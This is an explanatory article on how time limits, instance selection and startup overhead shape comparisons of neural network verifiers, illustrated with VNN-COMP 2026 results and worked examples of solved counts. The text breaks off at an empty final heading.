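# Time limits and cactus plots in comparisons of neural network verifiers

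## What a verifier comparison measures and why runs are stopped

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network meets a written requirement, or to find an input for which the network breaks it. Interest in verifiers grew out of adversarial examples, which are small, barely noticeable changes to an input that flip a network's prediction. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that none exist, and an engineer may need that proof before putting a network into an aircraft.

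To compare verifiers, researchers run each of them on the same set of problems and count the answers. Some runs would last for days, so researchers stop every run after a fixed number of seconds, the time limit. The count therefore depends on the time limit as well as on the tools and the problems. The choice of problems matters a good deal. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found no single tool that was best throughout.

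### One photograph and one radius

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier for it takes 3,072 numbers as input. It returns ten scores, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Suppose it correctly labels one photograph, x₀, as a cat. The requirement is that the label stay "cat" when each of the 3,072 values may shift by up to ε = 2/255, which is two steps of brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this property local robustness and ε the perturbation radius. Even in whole steps of brightness, there are 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, altered photographs, which is too many to check one by one.

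Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, state the general problem as deciding whether a network's output satisfies a given property for every input in a given domain. For the cat, the domain C is the box of all images within ε of x₀ in every value. Let m(x) be the score for "cat" minus the highest of the other nine scores. The property holds if m(x) > 0 everywhere in C, so the verifier must determine whether the minimum of m over C is positive.

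A network, a specification and a time limit form one instance. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as a hundred photographs for the same classifier. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses these definitions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on its 2026 edition. Because the time limit is part of the instance, the same photograph with limits of 100 seconds and 1,000 seconds makes two different instances.

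A run can end in five ways. The answer "sat" means that the tool has found a counterexample, an image in the box that gets another label, so the property is false. The answer "unsat" means that no such image exists and the tool has proved the property. The words are short for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" and refer to the specification file, which by convention describes a violation of the property. A tool returns "unknown" when it has finished everything it can do without reaching an answer. A timeout means that the tool was still working when the limit ran out. An error is a crash or other failure, for instance on a type of layer that the tool does not support.

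A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat answer. The organisers check a sat answer by feeding the counterexample to the network and looking at the output. An unsat answer comes with nothing comparable, so when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that returned sat. Under the competition's rules, a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, while unknown, timeout and error all earn zero. The published table of running times shows the same dash for all three, so anyone studying running times can't tell from it whether a tool ended with "unknown" after four seconds or was still computing at the limit.

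### From a quick attack to an exhaustive search

Most current tools work through three stages, with the cheap ones first.

The first stage is an attack, a search for a counterexample. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from some image in the box, changes the pixels in the direction that lowers m(x) fastest, moves any value that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. If m(x) drops to zero or below, the run ends with sat, often within a fraction of a second. If it does not, the property is still unproven, because the search may have missed a counterexample. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this stage in the verifier NeuralSAT, which runs two attack algorithms first and begins the exhaustive search only if both fail or exceed their own time limit.

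The tool then runs bound propagation, which tries to prove the property instead. It computes a lower bound on m(x) that holds everywhere in the box, and if that bound is positive, the property is proved. The network's nonlinear parts, typically the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), make this difficult, so bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Where z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the line αz lies below ReLU(z) for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the line u(z − l)/(u − l) lies above it.

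A toy network with a single input x between −1 and 1 shows what this costs. Let

f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

and let the property be f(x) > 0. The property is true, because the first ReLU is never smaller than the second, and the real minimum is 0.2. Now put in the lines. The argument of the second ReLU ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, which gives 0.25(x + 1) as the line above it. Therefore

f(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.25(x + 1) = −0.05 + (α − 0.25)x.

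The best slope, α = 0.25, gives a lower bound of −0.05. A negative lower bound neither proves nor disproves the property. CROWN sets its slopes by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient steps, but no slope gives a positive lower bound in this example.

The third stage, branch and bound, divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. In the toy problem, it splits at the first ReLU, giving the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x, the argument of the second now ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, and the second ReLU's linear upper bound becomes 0.5x. So f(x) ≥ 0.2 + 0.5x ≥ 0.2. For x < 0, both ReLUs are zero and f(x) = 0.2. Both halves have a positive lower bound, so the property holds on the whole interval.

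On a real network, the tool picks a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative, splits the problem into one part for each sign, and computes new bounds for both. It keeps splitting every part whose bound is still negative. It stops with unsat once all parts have positive bounds, or with sat if it finds a counterexample in any part. Otherwise it runs until the time limit. Modern tools do much of this in parallel. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the verifier α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts simultaneously on one graphics processor (GPU).

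The order of the stages can vary. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, documents α,β-CROWN settings that run the attack later for ACAS Xu, a set of small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. The order affects how soon easy sat answers arrive, which matters a lot with a two-second limit but hardly at all with a one-hour limit.

### Complete verifiers and exponential growth

A tool with only the first two stages is an incomplete verifier, so on some instances it will return "unknown" however long it runs. A complete verifier would decide every instance in its scope given enough time. Branch and bound is usually what makes a verifier complete, but splitting alone is not enough. Xu and colleagues pointed out that after several splits, some combinations of signs cannot occur for any input. If a bounding method does not detect that such a part is empty, it may keep reporting a negative bound for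 it until no ReLU is left to split, and the search then ends without an answer. Xu and colleagues therefore called a linear programming solver, which can detect the contradiction, but only where necessary. The later β-CROWN method builds the split conditions into bound propagation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that this method no longer needs to solve a linear program for every part.

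A complete verifier can need a very long time to finish, because each split replaces one subproblem with two, so n ReLUs with open signs can lead to as many as 2ⁿ subproblems. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds keep the actual number far lower, because the tool can drop a subproblem as soon as its bound turns positive. Still, clever splitting cannot remove the growth entirely. *E-Globe* (2026) traces the poor scaling of complete methods to the fact that exact verification is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Running time depends on the number of subproblems, which *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats as a good approximation of the total time for bounding.

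As a result, running times vary enormously among instances that look alike. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds, NeuralSAT found a counterexample on one ACAS Xu instance in 0.01 seconds (after a correction for startup overhead, the time a tool needs before it begins work on an instance). It took 43 seconds to find a proof for another, which several other tools did not solve. Newer networks are harder to verify. Before proposing a benchmark for the same competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out.

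Long verifier runs have to be stopped at some point, but a run gives little sign of how much longer it will take. After an hour, the search may be one split away from a proof or may need years more. Benchmark proposers mostly set the time limit according to how much computing time the whole comparison may use.

### Counting answers at a limit

The basic result of a comparison is the solved count, the number of instances that a tool answers correctly within the time limit. If Tᵢ is the tool's running time on instance i, then the solved count at limit t is N(t), the number of correctly answered instances with Tᵢ ≤ t. N(t) never decreases as t grows.

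Here is an invented comparison of two tools on six instances, with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Instance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 6 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 9 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 30 s |
| 5 | unknown after 12 s | 80 s |
| 6 | stopped at 300 s | 200 s |

All the answers are correct. Counting them at three limits gives:

| Limit t | N(t) for tool A | N(t) for tool B |
|---|---|---|
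| 5 s | 3 | 0 |
| 60 s | 4 | 4 |
| 300 s | 4 | 6 |

With a five-second limit, tool A wins and tool B looks useless, but with a 300-second limit, tool B solves every instance. A crossover point is a time limit at which the order of two tools by solved count reverses. Here the tools are level from 30 seconds until 80 seconds, when tool B solves its fifth instance and takes the lead, so the crossover point is 80 seconds. Two tools can cross more than once if each has its own group of instances that it solves within a short span of time.

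Tool A's run on instance 6 is censored, a term from statistics meaning that the limit cut the measurement short. We know only that the full run would take more than 300 seconds. The run on instance 5 also counts as unsolved, but there tool A stopped on its own after 12 seconds, so a longer limit would not have changed the result.

Because the runs are censored at 300 seconds, we can use the table above to work out N(t) only for limits up to 300 seconds, assuming the tools would have behaved the same way under a shorter limit. Tool A's count at 1,000 seconds, for example, may be four or five.

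### VNN-COMP and six of its tools

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is a large source of real running times. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon cloud machines, and each team chooses among several machine types of equal cost. In 2026 thirteen tools took part. The main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, whose time limits add up to about 132 hours per tool. An answer just before the limit earns as many points as an immediate one, so speed affects the ranking only when a tool runs out of time. The organisers publish each tool's running time on every instance it solved, so anyone can recount the solved instances at a shorter limit.

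A caution for all of these results is that developers see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them, whereas a practitioner typically uses a verifier without tuning it, as König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*.

Six of the 2026 tools will come up repeatedly:

- α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, and it won the regular track.
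- Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second. Its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it mixes several bounding techniques with its own branch-and-bound solver.
- NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth. It borrows from solvers for logical formulas the technique of learning from each dead end in the search, and its developers do not tune it to individual benchmarks.
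- NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, came fifth. It samples inputs for a counterexample and then computes the set of possible outputs, at first roughly and in the end exactly where it can, almost entirely on ordinary processors.
- Bright, from the University of Kent, came seventh. It is a branch-and-bound verifier still under development, and it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.
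- SuperSimple, Kaulen's own entry, came ninth. It is a deliberately minimal incomplete baseline that runs projected gradient descent, CROWN and α-CROWN and then returns "unknown".

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what the third stage contributes. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and had no results at all on some benchmarks. The contrast was starker on the benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where each tool found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 127 proofs and SuperSimple found none. However, the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

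## Choosing the time limit

In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits. The organisers require only that the limits of all instances in a benchmark add up to at most six hours. A proposer can include six instances with a limit of one hour each, for example, or 100 instances with a limit of 3.6 minutes each.

### Dividing six hours

Often the number of instances comes first and the limit follows by division. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, and 21,600/186 is just over 116, which explains the odd limit of 116 seconds. The proposers of a benchmark on traffic-sign recognition had 45 instances and gave each one 480 seconds. For safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, the proposers picked 1,080 specifications at random and gave each 20 seconds. Ladner and colleagues list the instance counts and total budgets for 2026, and the average limits follow from them:

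| Benchmark | Instances | Sum of limits | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 6.0 h | 3,600 s |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 6.0 h | 480 s |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15.0 h | 900 s |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 11.5 h | 600 s |
| CORA | 180 | 1.5 h | 30 s |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 h | 116 s |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 6.0 h | 20 s |

A time limit set by division does not depend on how long the instances need. Such a limit has worked well for ACAS Xu. Some of the first runs on these properties took days, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, each solved all 186 instances within the limit. The limit for the traffic-sign instances was four times as long, but only three tools solved any of them, and none found a proof.

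Two benchmarks in the table exceed the cap, so the organisers evidently do not enforce it strictly. One is ml4acopf, a benchmark on power grids. The other is LinearizeNN, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It had a limit of 900 seconds per instance, but the rule would have given it 360. The extra time seems to have achieved little, since nine tools solved all 60 instances.

In TLL Verify Bench, the time limit determines which instances are included. Its proposer generated 240 networks, 30 in each of eight sizes, and a script includes as many as fit into six hours at the chosen limit. A limit of 90 seconds would admit all 240, while the 2026 edition has 32 networks and a limit of about 600 seconds. Shortening the limit in the script therefore produces a different, larger set of networks, so solved counts at the two limits are not comparable.

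The cap has been six hours per benchmark since at least 2022, which limits the organisers' cloud costs. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives a price of around three dollars an hour for most of the machines, so running one tool cost at most about 18 dollars per benchmark. That year, the fastest tool on each instance earned two bonus points on top of the usual ten, and the second fastest earned one. The 2025 competition kept the cap but awarded no speed bonus (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 organisers did the same.

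Without a bonus for speed, the proposer's choice of limit matters more, and some proposers also compete. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, one of them jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. It presumably knew its own tool's running times when it set the limits. There is no sign that the team exploited this, and other tools beat α,β-CROWN on three of the seven. Still, it would be better if someone without an entry set the limits.

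### Limits in research papers

Researchers who run their own comparisons have no such cap, and their limits range from under a minute to an hour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for its behaviour. It uses α,β-CROWN for its guarantees and limits each query to 45 seconds of branch and bound. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sets a limit of 600 seconds for artificial instances that are provably robust and 360 seconds for instances from other benchmarks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tools analyse each neural network as a piece of software, with a limit of 900 seconds. König and colleagues allowed 3,600 seconds in their 2024 comparison, the longest of these limits.

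| Work | Limit | Machine | Purpose of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | 45 s of branch and bound | One GPU; two processor cores for one network | Guarantees during a search for circuits |
| *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* | 600 s or 360 s | 32 processor cores | Finding wrong answers and causes of timeouts |
| *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* | 900 s | Not compared here | Testing verifiers on network software |
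| Kaulen's runs, in Ladner and colleagues | 1,000 s | Not compared here | Measuring the difficulty of whole test sets |
| König and colleagues | 3,600 s | One processor core, or one GPU | Comparing tools as a practitioner would use them |

Most of these limits are round numbers, which suggests they were chosen more by convention than by calculation. Only the VNN-COMP limits have an explicit derivation, which is based on the cap.

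The same time limit also allows different amounts of computing on different machines. König and colleagues gave each processor-based tool one core for an hour, or 3,600 core-seconds. A tool that kept all 32 cores of the stress-test server busy for 600 seconds would use 19,200 core-seconds, more than five times as much. In the circuit search, between 1% and 1.6% of queries timed out on the three image datasets that ran on a GPU, compared with 5% on TaxiNet, which ran on only two processor cores. The TaxiNet network may be harder to verify, but the same 45 seconds certainly allowed less computing there. Memory can also end a run early. König and colleagues allowed their processor-based tools 3 GB per query, and a long search has to store many open subproblems.

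The averages that König and colleagues published allow a rough check of whether an hour was too long. They averaged each tool's running time over the instances that at least one tool of the same hardware class had solved, counting an unsolved run as 3,600 seconds. On ReLU networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, there were 2,308 such instances for the GPU tools. α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of them and averaged 96 seconds over all 2,308. The total is therefore about 221,600 seconds, of which the 61 unsolved runs account for 219,600. That leaves about 2,000 seconds for the 2,247 solved instances, or an average of roughly one second each.

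The same calculation for BaBSB, an older branch-and-bound tool that ran on one processor core, gives about 1,680 seconds per solved instance. No single limit suits both tools. The hour was far more than α,β-CROWN needed for nearly everything it could solve, but BaBSB needed much of it and would probably have solved more with a second hour.

König also tried dividing the hour between two tools, and on both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks this solved more instances than giving one tool the full hour. On the MNIST networks, VeriNet solved 1,799 of 2,500 instances with an hour per instance, while VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, together solved 1,817. On the CIFAR-10 networks, a similar pair solved 963 instances, against 915 for the better of the two alone.

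### Choosing the instances along with the limit

A limit of 100 seconds can be ample or too short, depending on the instances. In 2026, it applied to both CIFAR-100 and MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, found no proofs on CIFAR-100 but solved 149 of the 150 MalBeWare instances, so a better tool could solve only one more there.

Much of this contrast arises because the α,β-CROWN team had removed the CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN could verify. The team filtered TinyImageNet, a benchmark with larger images and 200 classes, in a similar way. SuperSimple found no proofs there either, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found 139 each. SuperSimple was bound to do badly on instances chosen because CROWN could not verify them, and it would do much better on the full test sets.

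Filtering also changes what a given limit appears to achieve. Suppose CROWN proves 800 of 1,000 images in under a second, and a complete verifier solves 120 of the remaining 200 within 100 seconds. On the full set, the verifier solves 80% with a one-second limit and 92% with a 100-second limit. On the filtered set, it solves 0% and 60%. The filtered benchmark separates strong tools better, but it makes short limits look useless even though they are enough for most images in the full set.

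For its benchmark of vision transformers (ViT), the team removed images that CROWN-like bounds could easily verify and images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. This leaves the instances on which the exhaustive search matters most, but it weakens the check on wrong answers, because the competition exposes a false "unsat" through a valid counterexample from another tool. In 2026 the verifier ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "unsat" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, did so on 123. ACT's result may be correct, but the benchmark offers little way to check, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

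Another way to adjust difficulty is to alter the networks. For their Relusplitter benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen took instances from earlier competitions and rewrote each network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify because more of its ReLUs can have inputs of either sign. They shortened the time limits for the original instances based on earlier results and gave the rewritten ones three times as long.

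Kaulen used the running times from the 60,000 α,β-CROWN runs directly to build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The properties came from six networks, 10,000 from each. Kaulen sorted each network's properties into four groups and sampled from each:

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Sampled per network | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
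| Timeout at 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |

This gives a good spread of difficulty in only 60 instances, with an average limit of 360 seconds. It also makes the benchmark far harder than the test sets it draws on, because timeouts were 5% of the original runs but make up 30% of the instances. The instances also represent very unequal numbers of properties. One wide CIFAR-10 network had 1,433 timeouts, so each of its three timeouts in the benchmark represents about 478 properties. Another network had 132 timeouts, so each of its three represents 44. A plain count of solved instances ignores these differences, so estimating how a tool would do on the full test sets requires weighting each instance by the number of properties it represents.

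Sorting instances by one tool's running time introduces a subtler bias. Eighteen instances are in the benchmark because α,β-CROWN failed on them, and a tool with different strengths may solve some of them easily. No instances were chosen because Vibecheck or NeuralSAT failed on them. Compared with a random sample, the selection therefore works against α,β-CROWN. It still came first, with 38 solved instances against 33 for Vibecheck, so the selection does not explain its win. The sampling also roughly fixes how α,β-CROWN's solved count grows with the time limit. On Kaulen's machine with the same settings, it would solve 12 instances within 10 seconds, 24 within 100 seconds and 42 within 1,000 seconds, so a plot of that curve mostly shows the sampling plan.

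Sorting by the median time of several tools would reduce this bias. Controlling difficulty without running any verifier would be more thorough. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* does this by constructing instances in a way that determines how loose simple bounds on the network will be. Verifiers slowed down or timed out as the looseness increased. Every instance is provably robust, so a timeout is known to be a missed proof.

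The team behind the verifier CORA chose a short limit to encourage fast verification, arguing that days of computing for one instance are often hard to justify. Its benchmark allows 30 seconds per instance on average, although the cap would have permitted 120, and two of the three methods used to train the benchmark's networks aim to make them easier to verify. CORA came eighth, and the leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved 152 of 180 instances. SuperSimple solved 147, so the exhaustive search added almost nothing with so little time, or on such networks.

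### For and against a long limit

With a fixed time budget, a shorter limit allows more instances, which makes the result more precise. If a tool solves a share p of n randomly chosen instances, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, this is 1.5 percentage points with safeNLP's 1,080 instances, 7.5 points with 45 instances and 20 points with six. A comparison on six one-hour instances therefore gives very little information about instances outside the set.

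Even these figures can be too optimistic. The 45 traffic-sign instances come from three networks, three images per network and five perturbation radii per image, so there are only nine independent choices of image. However, all the tools run on the same instances, which makes the estimated difference between two tools' shares more precise than either share alone.

Extra time also helps less as the limit grows. The search grows exponentially, so in the worst case doubling the limit lets a verifier split only one more ReLU. It therefore makes sense to compare limits by their ratio rather than their difference. Raising the limit from 10 seconds to 100 may matter a great deal, but raising it from 3,600 to 3,700 will hardly ever matter.

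The best argument for a long limit is that verifiers can keep producing correct answers for a long time. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the 900 seconds, whereas nearly all the wrong ones came in the first few seconds. A limit of ten seconds would have kept most of the errors and lost most of the correct answers. That matters a lot under a scoring rule like VNN-COMP's, where one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. More time would not have helped every run, though, since almost a third of the inconclusive ones ended within seconds because many verifiers rejected the instance.

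Results under a long limit are also less sensitive to a slightly slower machine or to startup overhead, and anyone can later recount them at a shorter limit. The main disadvantage of a long limit is the time spent on runs that never finish. Another 1,000 seconds for each of the 2,994 properties that timed out in Kaulen's runs could take up to 35 days of machine time.

### A procedure for setting the limit

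The intended use should come first, because it determines both the budget and what a timeout means.

Someone who certifies a whole test set wants the certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. A timeout counts as a failure here, so a short limit makes the network look worse than it is. In Kaulen's figures for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the narrower of two networks had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% timeouts, and the wider one had 60.28% with 14.33% timeouts. If every timed-out property were true, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%. So even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the results don't show which network is more robust. For this use, the limit should be long enough that the share of timeouts is smaller than the difference one hopes to report.

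A check during training needs a much shorter limit, since it runs repeatedly and is mainly used to show a trend. With 200 images and ten seconds each, one check takes at most about 33 minutes. The limit must stay the same from check to check, or an apparent improvement may only reflect a longer limit.

For a single safety case, such as one property of a collision-avoidance network, a time limit of hours or days can be reasonable, and a precise average over many instances does not matter. A tool that ranks first with a 20-second limit may be a poor choice for this job.

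The next step is a pilot. Draw perhaps 50 instances at random from the same source as the final ones, and run every tool on them on the final machine, with a limit several times longer than the one under consideration. Then count the late answers, those that arrived in the last half of the allowed time. In the notation of the solved count, this number is N(t) − N(t/2). Suppose a pilot with 50 instances and a limit of 1,000 seconds gives these invented results:

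| Limit t | N(t) for tool A | N(t) for tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 125 s | 36 | 20 |
| 250 s | 38 | 27 |
| 500 s | 39 | 34 |
| 1,000 s | 40 | 40 |

At 1,000 seconds, tools A and B have solved the same number of instances, but one of tool A's answers came close to the limit, compared with six of tool B's. Tool A has nearly stopped solving new instances, while tool B would probably take the lead with more time. Reporting a tie without mentioning this would be a mistake.

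Late answers also give a simple test of whether a ranking is stable. If tool A leads tool B at limit t by more than A's number of late answers, it leads at every limit between t/2 and t. This is because A had already solved more instances by t/2 than B solves by t, and solved counts never fall. In the example, tool A leads by 11 at 250 seconds and has two late answers, so it leads at every limit from 125 to 250 seconds. The test does not cover longer limits, and in the example the lead disappears by 1,000 seconds.

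If no tool has many late answers, a shorter limit is enough, and the time saved can go into more instances. If one tool has many, the limit should be longer, or the conclusion should be explicitly about short runs. But a small pilot can miss late answers. If none appear among 50 instances, their true share could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Researchers should fix the limit before the final runs and exclude the pilot instances from those runs. A researcher who picks the limit after seeing the final times can, perhaps unintentionally, pick one at which a favoured tool wins. VNN-COMP's schedule guards against this because proposers submit benchmarks between April and June, before the organisers run the tools in July. Fixing the limit early also helps the tools divide their time. Each VNN-COMP tool receives the limit with the network and the specification, so it can set in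 advance how long to spend on the attack before starting the exhaustive search.

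## When the clock starts

A measured running time includes more than the search for an answer. When the limit is 20 or 30 seconds, the time spent on other steps can determine which tool ranks first.

### What a running time contains

A typical run begins when the program starts, loads libraries such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and reserves the GPU. The program then reads the network and the specification and converts them to its own format. Some tools also compile the network's operations into code for the GPU. The attack, the bound propagation and the search begin only after these steps. At the end, the tool writes its answer, including any counterexample, and shuts down.

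For a given network, everything except verification takes about the same time on easy and hard instances. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report that importing TensorFlow and acquiring the GPU takes about five seconds in some cases. Some ACAS Xu verification takes less than one second, so without a correction, most of the measured time would be spent loading libraries.

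VNN-COMP restarts each tool for every instance, so every measured time includes startup overhead. To estimate this overhead, the organisers add trivial networks to the runs and take each tool's shortest time over all instances. The corrected time is T = W − o, where W is the measured time and o is the tool's overhead.

In 2021 and 2022, the organisers used corrected times to award the bonus for speed. They dropped the bonus in 2023 and, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), used the overhead only to adapt the time limits. The 2026 rules are a little confusing because the organisers subtract the overhead from the running time in one sentence and only adapt the limits in another. Both methods give the same solved count if a tool with overhead o gets o extra seconds, since for a running time W and a limit t, W − o ≤ t exactly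 when W ≤ t + o.

The overheads that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026 range from 0.9 seconds for nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that runs without a GPU, to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Six of the 13 tools show how much of a limit the startup would use up without a correction:

| Tool | Overhead | Share of 20 s | Share of 30 s | Share of 116 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 s | 5% | 3% | 1% |
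| Vibecheck | 1.7 s | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| NeuralSAT | 3.2 s | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| α,β-CROWN | 5.6 s | 28% | 19% | 5% |
| NNV | 8.2 s | 41% | 27% | 7% |
| ACT | 10.9 s | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Without the correction for startup time, ACT would have only about nine of safeNLP's 20 seconds left for verification. Even with the correction, the machine time used for startup must be paid for. Over safeNLP's 1,080 instances, it comes to about 3.3 hours for ACT and about 16 minutes for nnenum.

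### Recounting LSNC-ReLU

LSNC-ReLU is a benchmark of 80 instances on the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor drone. The time limit averages about 27 seconds, and both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solve every instance. In the published times, α,β-CROWN is faster at finding the 12 counterexamples, taking about 0.3 seconds each, while Vibecheck takes 1.5 to 5.8 seconds. Vibecheck is faster at proving the other 68 properties, taking 9.4 to 11.6 seconds each, compared with 12.8 to 16.0 for α,β-CROWN.

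These times appear to have the overhead already subtracted. α,β-CROWN's overhead is 5.6 seconds, and by definition no run can be shorter than that, yet the table has many entries for it around 0.3 seconds, and some below 0.01 seconds on the malware benchmark. The sentence in the rules about subtracting overhead supports this reading, as does earlier practice. In the organisers' repository for 2021, *vnncomp2021 results*, a run by nnenum has a raw time of 7.374 seconds, and subtracting an overhead of 1.0 gives the published 6.4. The 2026 report has no such worked example, so the subtraction is only an inference for that year, though a fairly safe one.

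If it is right, adding the overhead back to a published time recovers the time that a stopwatch would have shown, apart from rounding. The solved counts can then be worked out both ways:

| Limit t | α,β-CROWN, published | Vibecheck, published | α,β-CROWN, with startup | Vibecheck, with startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 s | 12 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 s | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 s | 12 | 80 | 12 | 63–65 |
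| 20 s | 80 | 80 | 66–68 | 80 |

The ranges arise because a few runs land exactly on the limit after rounding.

In the published times, α,β-CROWN has solved 12 instances at five seconds and Vibecheck has solved 8. With startup included, Vibecheck has still solved 8 by then, but α,β-CROWN has solved none because it has barely begun work. At 20 seconds, the two are tied in the published times, but Vibecheck leads by at least 12 instances when startup is included.

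Including startup time also changes when each tool leads. In the published times, α,β-CROWN leads until 5.8 seconds, the tools are tied until 9.4 seconds, and Vibecheck then leads until α,β-CROWN catches up at 16.0 seconds. With startup included, Vibecheck takes the first lead at 3.2 seconds. α,β-CROWN overtakes it at about 5.9 seconds, when it returns all its counterexamples almost at once. Vibecheck catches up at 7.5 seconds and leads again from 11.1 until 21.6 seconds.

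This did not affect the competition result, because both tools finish every instance within the average limit even with startup included. It would matter to anyone using the published table to choose a tool for a five-second check.

### When to subtract the overhead

Whether to subtract the startup overhead depends on how many queries one process handles. Suppose a tool starts once and then answers n queries about the same network. The total time is the overhead o plus the sum of the corrected times, so startup adds an average of only o/n per query. With 1,000 images and α,β-CROWN's overhead, that is less than 0.006 seconds per image, so subtracting the overhead gives an accurate time per image. Restarting the tool for every image would add 5,600 seconds in total, or more than an hour and a half.

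Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, argue that most practical settings involve many specifications for one network. They suggest giving tools a batch of properties at once, which would make the correction largely unnecessary. In 2026 the organisers still listed batch processing among their ideas for future competitions.

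Subtracting the overhead is misleading when queries are run one at a time. Loading the libraries adds to the time for an engineer who changes a network and checks a single property, and for a program that launches the verifier separately for each query, so the relevant time is W. For example, the counterexample that NeuralSAT found in 0.01 seconds on ACAS Xu would have taken such a user about 3.2 seconds.

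Startup overhead matters less once a tool answers even a few queries in one process. On the LSNC-ReLU counterexamples, α,β-CROWN averages about 0.3 seconds per query after startup and Vibecheck about 2.9. If each tool could answer n such queries in one process, the totals would be roughly 5.6 + 0.3n seconds for α,β-CROWN and 1.7 + 2.9n seconds for Vibecheck. Vibecheck is faster for one query, at 4.6 seconds against 5.9, but α,β-CROWN would already be faster for two, at 6.2 seconds against 7.5.

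One can also argue against subtracting overhead at all, because doing so removes any reason for developers to make their tools start faster. But much of the startup time comes from the choice of libraries and has little to do with the verification method. The best solution is to publish the overheads alongside the raw times, so that readers can decide whether to subtract them.

### What the correction misses

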